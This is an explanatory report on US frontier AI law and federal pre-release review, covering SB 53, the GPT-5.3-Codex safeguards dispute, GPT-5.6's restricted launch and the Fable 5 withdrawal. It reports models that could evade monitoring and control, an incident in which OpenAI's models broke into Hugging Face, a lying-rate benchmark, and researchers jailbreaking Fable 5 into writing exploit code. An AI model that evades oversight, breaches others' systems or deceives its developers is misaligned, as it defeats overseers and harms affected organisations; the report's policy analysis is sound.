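These numbers measure harm, and nobody can compare an evaluation score of 26 passes out of 40 with 50 deaths. Each large developer has to connect scores to harm itself, in a published framework that describes how it assesses whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and how it reduces that risk. The bill requires the developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the framework, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. Because the developer must implement the framework as well as publish it, the promises in it become legal duties.

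Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists three other main duties. A developer must publish a report before it releases a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the California Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. It has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who work on risk assessment from retaliation if they report a violation.

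Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, which apply when a developer fails to follow its framework, fails to file a required report or makes a misleading statement. Kumayama and colleagues note that SB 53 creates no new liability for the harm itself, so victims of an AI-assisted attack gain no new way to recover their losses from the developer.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend the general approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the reasons for them, and government bodies can then check what the companies say. (One of the report's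 writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services.)

California's SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer and colleagues agree that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, though they regard the law as a good first step. No California official has to read a developer's test results before a release, whereas the EU's AI Office at least receives an unredacted report.

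### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Both rely on company frameworks as SB 53 does, but differ from it in timing, penalties and supervision.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
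| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

If a company discovers an incident on 1 March 2028 that all three states require it to report, it would have until 4 March to tell New York and Illinois, and until 16 March to tell California. Companies will probably work to the shorter deadline. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says reports in Illinois go to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, who alone can enforce the law. New York is creating an office within its Department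 of Financial Services to oversee developers.

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) identifies the audit as the main difference between the Illinois law and the other two. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it has complied. The search for breaches would then no longer be left to the company, journalists and whistleblowers. But because the auditor checks compliance, it would catch Developer A's missing monitoring and might have nothing to report about Developer B.

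Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and argues that they amount to a national standard, because companies release the same models everywhere. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. For capability thresholds, "harmonized" seems more accurate, since a company can write one framework and publish it in all three states. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few large developers could avoid the rules by staying out of them.

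### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

The first public dispute over whether a company had followed its framework came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and completing long programming tasks, and treated it as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

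OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, each linked to a skill that OpenAI had found in past attacks causing severe harm. One used professional hacking puzzles, on which the new model did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. Another, Cyber Range, simulated whole attacks on a network. The model solved 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeded only 5% of the time would have about a 56% chance of passing each one.

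The remaining test, CVE-Bench, measured how consistently the model could find and exploit flaws in web applications. The model scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough for High. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts. If this test decided the classification, a difference this small moved the model into High.

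OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary for High but not sufficient, because none of them includes a properly defended target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out, so it was activating the associated safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the stronger claim that this was the company's first model that "hits" High, as Fortune (2026) reported.

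### The disputed wording

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, alleged that one set of safeguards was missing. The disagreement is about one row of a table in OpenAI's framework. The table pairs the risks of a High cyber model with the safeguards it needs. OpenAI lists safeguards "against misalignment" that such a model requires "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning widespread use inside the company. These safeguards should stop a model from evading human control and doing severe harm.

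The matching description of the risk covers models that could get around OpenAI's controls, such as monitoring, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The list of safeguards does not include this autonomy condition. A model with long-range autonomy can carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without a person directing it.

The Midas Project's case, set out in steps, is:

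1. A model that is High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company.
2. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and used it internally on a large scale.
3. The required safeguards were not in place.
4. SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its framework, so OpenAI broke the law.

OpenAI's defence is:

1. The safeguards exist to prevent the harm described beside them in the table.
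2. That harm requires both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, so the safeguards are necessary only for a model that has both.
3. GPT-5.3-Codex did not show long-range autonomy, so OpenAI did not have to apply them.

OpenAI came close to conceding that the safeguards were missing. It was monitoring its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this did not prevent harm in the way that a formal report on internal safeguards would require.

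OpenAI did not argue that the duty excluded a model it had only treated as High, and Altman's use of "hits" would have made that argument awkward. As reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's reply also did not contest that the Preparedness Framework was legally binding. The dispute was therefore about whether the requirement for safeguards depended on a model having autonomy, and whether this model had it.

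### Was the wording ambiguous?

OpenAI said in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and had always meant the safeguards to apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied, "It doesn't look ambiguous to me." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

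The best evidence for OpenAI's reading is a critic's essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, ten months before the dispute. It described the safeguards as "probably" required for any High cyber model, but added in a footnote that they might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy. The author distrusted OpenAI and had no reason to invent an excuse for it. The table's layout also gives OpenAI's reading some support. It matches safeguards against misuse to the risk of more cyberattacks, and safeguards against misalignment to the risk of a model that gets around its controls, which is the risk whose description mentions autonomy.

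The rest of the framework supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI made the safeguards conditional on large-scale internal use, and could easily have added another condition. A different table already covers long-range autonomy. One potential response it lists is that OpenAI will require a report on misalignment safeguards if an autonomous model is also High in any tracked area. If the cyber requirement also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that response.

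The framework also allows a developer to argue in such a report that the model lacks the autonomy to cause severe harm. This suggests that OpenAI should have given its Safety Advisory Group evidence to review that the model's limited autonomy met the requirement, instead of treating limited autonomy as a reason why the requirement did not apply. If so, OpenAI needed to make that argument to the group, but it might not have needed any new technical controls.

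The Midas Project's reading is probably better, but the text is less clear than some critics say. A court might have trouble choosing between the readings. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they can also be reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule.

OpenAI's clarification does little to settle the question, because OpenAI stood to benefit from it and published it on the day of the release. Its engineers had also used early versions of the model before the clarification, to debug the model's training and manage its deployment. SB 53 allows a company to change its framework, so OpenAI could have published new wording before it used the model widely. It promised in February to make its meaning more explicit in a later version of the framework, but was still preparing that version in August, according to eWeek's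 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Without the clarification, outsiders might not have noticed that the safeguards were missing, and OpenAI's statement that it was activating the safeguards associated with High would have been more misleading. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could protect OpenAI from a penalty for that statement, but it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

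### Could OpenAI show that the model lacked autonomy?

Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, it still had to judge how autonomous the model was. It told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold for it. It relied partly on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer.

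Independent testing gave OpenAI some support. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on a set of multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of them. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that the model was good at bounded tasks but could not reason coherently across stages or adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. One would expect these weaknesses in a model that can't run a long attack alone.

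Other results suggested the opposite. The model scored 77.3% on TerminalBench, up from 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI itself mentioned "improved long-horizon autonomy" when describing the Cyber Range results. CAISI testers saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project noted that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

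The evidence makes it plausible that the model fell short of long-range autonomy, but it does not rule out the capability. OpenAI had similarly mixed evidence about hacking, but applied the safeguards in that case because it could not rule out the capability. For autonomy, it did not apply them, because the model had not demonstrated the capability. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have used the cautious standard both times, in which case the safeguards were necessary even on OpenAI's reading of the framework.

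His safety argument is good, because an undetected capability is equally dangerous in either case. His legal argument is weaker. The framework attaches duties to capabilities that a model has or reaches, and it does not clearly require OpenAI to assume that a model has long-range autonomy until it can prove otherwise. OpenAI could therefore choose how much proof it needed for each capability, and that choice determined which safeguards it had to apply.

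### Did the Attorney General act?

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. As far as is publicly known, it has not brought a case against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. This does not mean that it accepted OpenAI's reading, since it may have investigated privately, decided the wording was too unclear, or had more urgent work.

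The same safeguards came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune reported that experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment during internal use. The incident showed that a model could get around a company's controls during internal use, which the disputed safeguards were supposed to prevent. It did not prove that OpenAI had broken its framework in February, since it happened five months later.

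### Does the law reward vague promises?

OpenAI got into this dispute because of a sentence that SB 53 had not required it to write. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires a company only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". Mowshowitz sees an opportunity in this, because the public can hold OpenAI to its promise, but also a flaw, because the law punishes the company for making a good commitment and admitting that it had not met it.

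The fines alone are unlikely to deter a large developer. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and one that only just meets SB 53's revenue threshold takes in that much in less than 18 hours. Mowshowitz says he would not delay the release by a day to avoid fines of a few million dollars. Bad publicity is probably a bigger deterrent, because the headline "OpenAI broke the law" is much easier to understand than an argument about a table.

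A company can reduce both risks by publishing a less specific framework for legal purposes. Anthropic did something like this with its Frontier Compliance Framework, published shortly before SB 53 took effect. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher says the document is significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which has an interest in the dispute, but the difference between the two documents is still relevant.

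OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026, less than four months after the dispute began. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is now OpenAI's official framework under SB 53. The framework's second cyber tier has almost the same definition as High in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI promises only "appropriate" mitigations that bring the risk down to an acceptable level. The new framework omits the disputed requirement for safeguards during large-scale internal use.

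If OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex today, the Midas Project would find it much harder to allege a breach of the official framework. It would have to show that the remaining risk was unacceptable by a standard OpenAI itself applies, or that OpenAI had not followed its own process for deciding, because a missing safeguard alone would not be enough.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to write a separate document, since it needed a framework with a broader scope to comply with both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Its Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while SB 53 covers harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework also leaves out harmful manipulation, which the Code requires companies to consider. The need for a broader scope doesn't explain why the safeguards in the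 new document are less specific.

The more detailed promises may still have some legal force. OpenAI says the two frameworks together describe its practices, and an Attorney General could cite that statement. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers statements outside the official framework, and Kumayama and colleagues note that California's false advertising law may also apply. But a company that makes no precise promise in its official framework removes the simplest ground for a penalty.

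### Does it discourage companies from declaring a threshold crossed?

A company can also be under pressure not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, if its framework then requires expensive safeguards or a pause. This pressure existed before SB 53. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A legal penalty for failing to act after a declaration would presumably add to the pressure.

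OpenAI's behaviour offers some evidence against this worry. After SB 53 took effect, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof, and in August 2026 it announced that Astra might have reached Critical. The second decision came with tighter security for training and testing its models, which OpenAI said had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A company trying mainly to avoid legal duties would have had good reason to wait for stronger evidence.

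Neither case is a very hard test, though. OpenAI did not accept that treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High required the most burdensome safeguards. By the time of the Astra announcement, the attack on Hugging Face had made it difficult for OpenAI to claim that its models were harmless. A better test would be a company that could avoid a costly, precisely worded legal duty by quietly classifying a model below a threshold, but outsiders might never find out if it did.

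Numerical thresholds can make a breach easier to see, but companies can also aim to score just below them. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A later model scored 49%. That model may really have been more honest, but if xAI's promise had been legally binding, a score two percentage points higher would have made deploying it a breach.

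SB 53 encourages companies to be honest about whether they have kept their written promises. A company that hides a missing safeguard risks penalties for both the breach and misleading the public, and the law protects employees who report it. The law therefore seems more likely to discourage companies from making precise promises than from admitting they broke them.

Illinois's audits will not correct this by themselves. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its legal framework, because the framework is so easy to comply with. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) answers the broader criticism by arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, since the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. California could accept that argument and still require each framework to state which safeguards follow from each threshold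 and under what conditions, while companies continued to choose the thresholds and safeguards themselves. Singer and colleagues list the right level of detail among the questions California still has to settle.

A rule of that kind would have required OpenAI to say clearly, before the release, whether the safeguards depended on autonomy, but OpenAI could still have chosen the weaker version.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

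In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to add safety requirements to the law itself. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These incidents would include models getting past another organisation's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

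The proposal would fill a gap in SB 53. Under that law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known. OpenAI might have had to report it under the category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk, but lawyers could argue about whether the attack fits that description. A direct duty to monitor models during testing would apply before anyone had to classify an incident.

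If California required monitoring by statute, the state would also set the standard instead of the companies. In February, whether OpenAI had to guard against a misaligned model during internal use depended on how one read its own framework. Under a statute, companies could not avoid monitoring by using vaguer wording or deciding that a model lacked autonomy. The state would still have to define adequate monitoring, and OpenAI's after-the-fact system from February might or might not qualify.

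Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI made a similar argument when opposing state rules in 2025, writing that large firms can absorb compliance costs while "early-stage teams often cannot". The objection would be strong if the new duties covered every developer, but it is much weaker if they apply only above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, which exempts almost every start-up. Kimura thinks the change could both help OpenAI commercially and be necessary for safety.

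## How does the US federal government review models before release?

The federal government tests some models itself before release, whereas state laws leave testing to the developers. No federal law requires developers to take part in the federal tests or wait for the results.

The Trump administration at first loosened federal oversight, rescinding on its first day in office a Biden-era requirement for companies to submit safety tests (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Some pre-release access continued by agreement. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) mentions earlier agreements that gave a Commerce Department agency access to major models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a secret threshold, a leading role for an intelligence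 agency and a way to give selected organisations early access.

### What Section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cyber-defence agency, 60 days to set up the review. They had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department. The official text in the Federal Register has three clauses.

Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. A model that was poor at hacking would not reach this threshold, even if it could help someone make a biological virus.

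The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, which could mean setting the general threshold or classifying a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the phrase to cover both, and objects that nobody outside the process could catch the director's mistakes.

Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of seeing its own score. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. For example, the hypothetical developer whose model passed 26 of 40 hacking exercises would not know the government's exercises or the pass mark.

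Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners.

The 30 days in the second step end when trusted partners get access, although news reports often describe this step as a review before public release. If a developer gives the government access on 1 September, admits trusted partners on 1 October and plans a public release on 1 November, only September counts towards the limit. The order sets no maximum for the trusted-partner stage, so the whole process could take much longer than 30 days.

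Early access is meant to help defenders. A bank could use a covered model to find flaws in its own software before criminals get the same model. Another section of the order directs CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use such models where appropriate. But the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and early access to the best model could also give them a large commercial advantage.

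Clause (c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order does not rule out blocking a release, however, because a later section preserves the powers that other laws give to government departments. The Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer that thought officials were treating the voluntary framework as compulsory would need to base its case on some other law.

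Section 3 does not specify what should happen after a test. The order doesn't link the "covered frontier model" label to any particular safeguard, require a developer to fix what testers find, or set a standard for release. Officials and the developer have to work out between themselves how the results affect the release decision.

The Congressional Research Service identifies other gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would also give hackers a reason to attack those systems.

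### GPT-5.6, before the rules were ready

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready for release after Trump signed the order but before the benchmark and framework were due. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June.

On 25 June, the news site Axios reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its next model to a small set of government-approved partners (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios said the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

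The details came from unnamed sources. One said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, meaning it was comparable to Anthropic's Mythos models, and because officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. A source also told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved the model.

OpenAI confirmed the request the next day, when it opened a limited preview of the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies were taking part with the government's approval. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would need to approve each customer.

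OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the arrangement more mildly, referring to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sharing a list informs officials without giving them the veto that an approval requirement would. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback. That feedback could have been only advisory, but it was a veto in practice if OpenAI dropped every customer that officials objected to.

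OpenAI complied with the process because it considered doing so the "strongest path to broader availability" in the coming weeks. But it argued that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders.

On 7 July, a source told Axios that OpenAI had received a "green light" for a broad launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had done additional testing, and that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A White House official rejected the term, saying in a statement that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

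OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, OpenAI itself had said that it had a green light from government leaders. OpenAI and the White House therefore disagreed about whether the government gave permission, and the dispute did not depend only on an anonymous source.

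### What evidence did the public see?

The cyber results OpenAI published with the preview came from its own evaluation. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while using about a third as many output tokens. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested. OpenAI concluded that Sol had not reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

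These results fit both OpenAI's account and the anonymous official explanation, since a model can be "Mythos-like" and still fall short of Critical. But they don't show that Sol had crossed a government threshold, because the order did not require one until August. OpenAI's more general reason for releasing the model in phases was that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools.

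OpenAI also reported using more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many prompts. That is equivalent to running a thousand chips for about 29 days. The figure measures the effort OpenAI put into the search, but not how many jailbreaks it found or how many still worked at release.

The public knows much less about what the government found. Axios reported that CAISI had tested the model, but gave no scores. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, and Smillie notes that he did not describe them. They could have been new filters, different rules for customers or changes to the model itself. Without the government's findings and a list of the changes, outsiders can't tell whether the review found a serious problem or whether the 13-day delay made anyone safer.

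Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order.

### The unpublished August framework

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House showed it to companies at a meeting the next day. More than ten companies attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the text may have changed afterwards.

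Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from anonymous sources. Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest account, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) adds separate sources for one important point.

| Reported term | Basis | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. | Axios, from several unnamed people | The framework does not clearly define either condition. |
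| It excludes open models. | Axios, and three unnamed people who spoke to Dahlkamp and colleagues | How the government will deal with risks from these models |
| During the review, developers keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. | Axios, from unnamed people | How strict these controls must be |
| Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review. | Axios, from unnamed people | Who decides if they disagree |
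| Trusted partners receive early access. | The published order | Who qualifies, and whether foreign governments can |

"State of the art" is hard to apply as a standard without a definition. If the leading model completes 90% of a set of hacking tasks and a rival completes 86%, the rival's developer can't tell whether its model is covered. The standard also rises as the leading model improves, so a model that qualifies in August might not in December.

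The phrase "national security risks" could cover more than the order's cyber benchmark measures, such as help with biological weapons. If the reported wording is accurate, outsiders don't know whether a model needs a high cyber score to qualify or officials can rely on other evidence.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This would reduce the problem, described in the first section, of combining tests of one version with safeguards from another. But developers would have less time to fix serious problems before the planned launch.

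Excluding open models is harder to justify on safety grounds. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so the developer can't withdraw it later, and a review before release would be especially valuable.

There are practical arguments for excluding open models. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American ones. Many of the strongest come from Chinese developers, which would have little reason to submit them to an American intelligence agency. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer calls the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and says it was never the right tool for Chinese models. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, warns in the same article that it could help Chinese open-source companies. The reported exemption depends on how a developer releases a model, so an open model as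 capable as GPT-5.6 Sol would still be exempt.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right had asked for the framework to be published and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. Large companies that attended the preview can prepare for the review, while a smaller company that expects to build a covered model next year may have to guess what officials will ask for.

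It was also unclear who was in charge. In August, the National Cyber Director, the Treasury secretary and the Commerce secretary were leading the work together, and 高 reports that the White House had not made any one department or official fully responsible.

In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story based on unnamed sources, reported a further change: the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre to report informally to a White House office. The story calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence. If the same office negotiates with companies over releases, it could influence both the test results and the decisions based on them.

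### Is this licensing in practice?

In a formal licensing system, a company breaks the law if it sells a product without permission. Nobody has shown that OpenAI legally needed permission to release GPT-5.6. Critics claim instead that a company may feel unable to release a model until officials are satisfied, even if no law requires it to wait.

A developer could have a financial reason to agree to a preview even without an explicit threat. Suppose a two-week limited preview would cost it $50 million in lost sales, while an order to withdraw the model would cost it $1 billion. The developer should agree to the preview if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of such an order by more than five percentage points (50/1,000). After the government's action against Anthropic, a developer could easily think the increase would be larger than that.

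The Center for American Progress says that no developer could treat such a request as optional after that. It points to a post in which Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. So OpenAI changed its plans because of the request. That doesn't prove it feared an order, and a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. But cooperating on tests is a much smaller concession than letting officials approve customers. OpenAI also said it agreed because this was the best path to a wider release, which suggests it thought a wider release depended on the government's attitude.

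People with quite different politics have reached similar conclusions. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said the country had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules, Roytburg and Nolan report in Fortune. A post from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary" regime. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, called the system for approving models "almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reports.

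Critics mainly worry that an informal system can have the effect of licensing without its usual protections. A company that is refused a licence can normally point to published criteria and challenge the decision, but one that agrees to a request has no formal decision to challenge. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the Democratic National Committee, or a president holding back one company's model while letting a competitor his family has invested in go ahead. These abuses are hypothetical, but outsiders would have trouble finding out about them without public criteria or disclosure.

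The administration replies that companies remain free to choose. The White House official who denied giving a green light pointed to clause (c) and said that any tests or meetings were voluntary. Just Security supports part of this legal position, arguing that the administration could not have created a mandatory permit system without using an existing statute or getting a new law from Congress, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt.

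This reply answers the claim that the order itself requires a licence, but not the claim that companies comply because they fear other government powers. 高 reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, calls the arrangement "soft compliance". She thinks a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. The administration's case would be much more convincing if a developer refused such a request, released its model and suffered no retaliation.

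Ropes & Gray describes another way voluntary rules can become hard to refuse. If most large developers take part, customers and investors may start to treat the review as a normal standard of care, and a company that stays out may have to explain why. This would happen even under an administration that never threatened anyone. The pressure to take part might also improve safety, if the review finds real problems.

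Some secrecy has a clear security purpose. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that a classified benchmark can prevent adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions, so a high score is more likely to reflect real ability.

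Those reasons apply to the test questions and perhaps to the exact threshold, but they are much weaker for the rest of the framework. The order doesn't require officials to classify the rest, and the White House has already shown it to more than ten companies. Hickok also objects that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress. The government could publish the criteria for trusted partners, the time limits and the name of the official who makes the final decision without helping anyone pass a hacking test or break into a network.

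## Why were Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn in June 2026?

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep the models from all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models. Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The department removed its remaining controls on 30 June.

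### From launch to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one underlying model with different safeguards. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which had strong filters, to the public. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's launch results, reported in SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when testers did not try to evade them, and more than 1,000 hours of deliberate attempts produced a handful of jailbreaks.

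A source close to Anthropic said that the company had notified officials of the release several times in advance and that they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a similar source as saying the government had approved the release. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side.

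Amazon's researchers then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy was also worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' strongest models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

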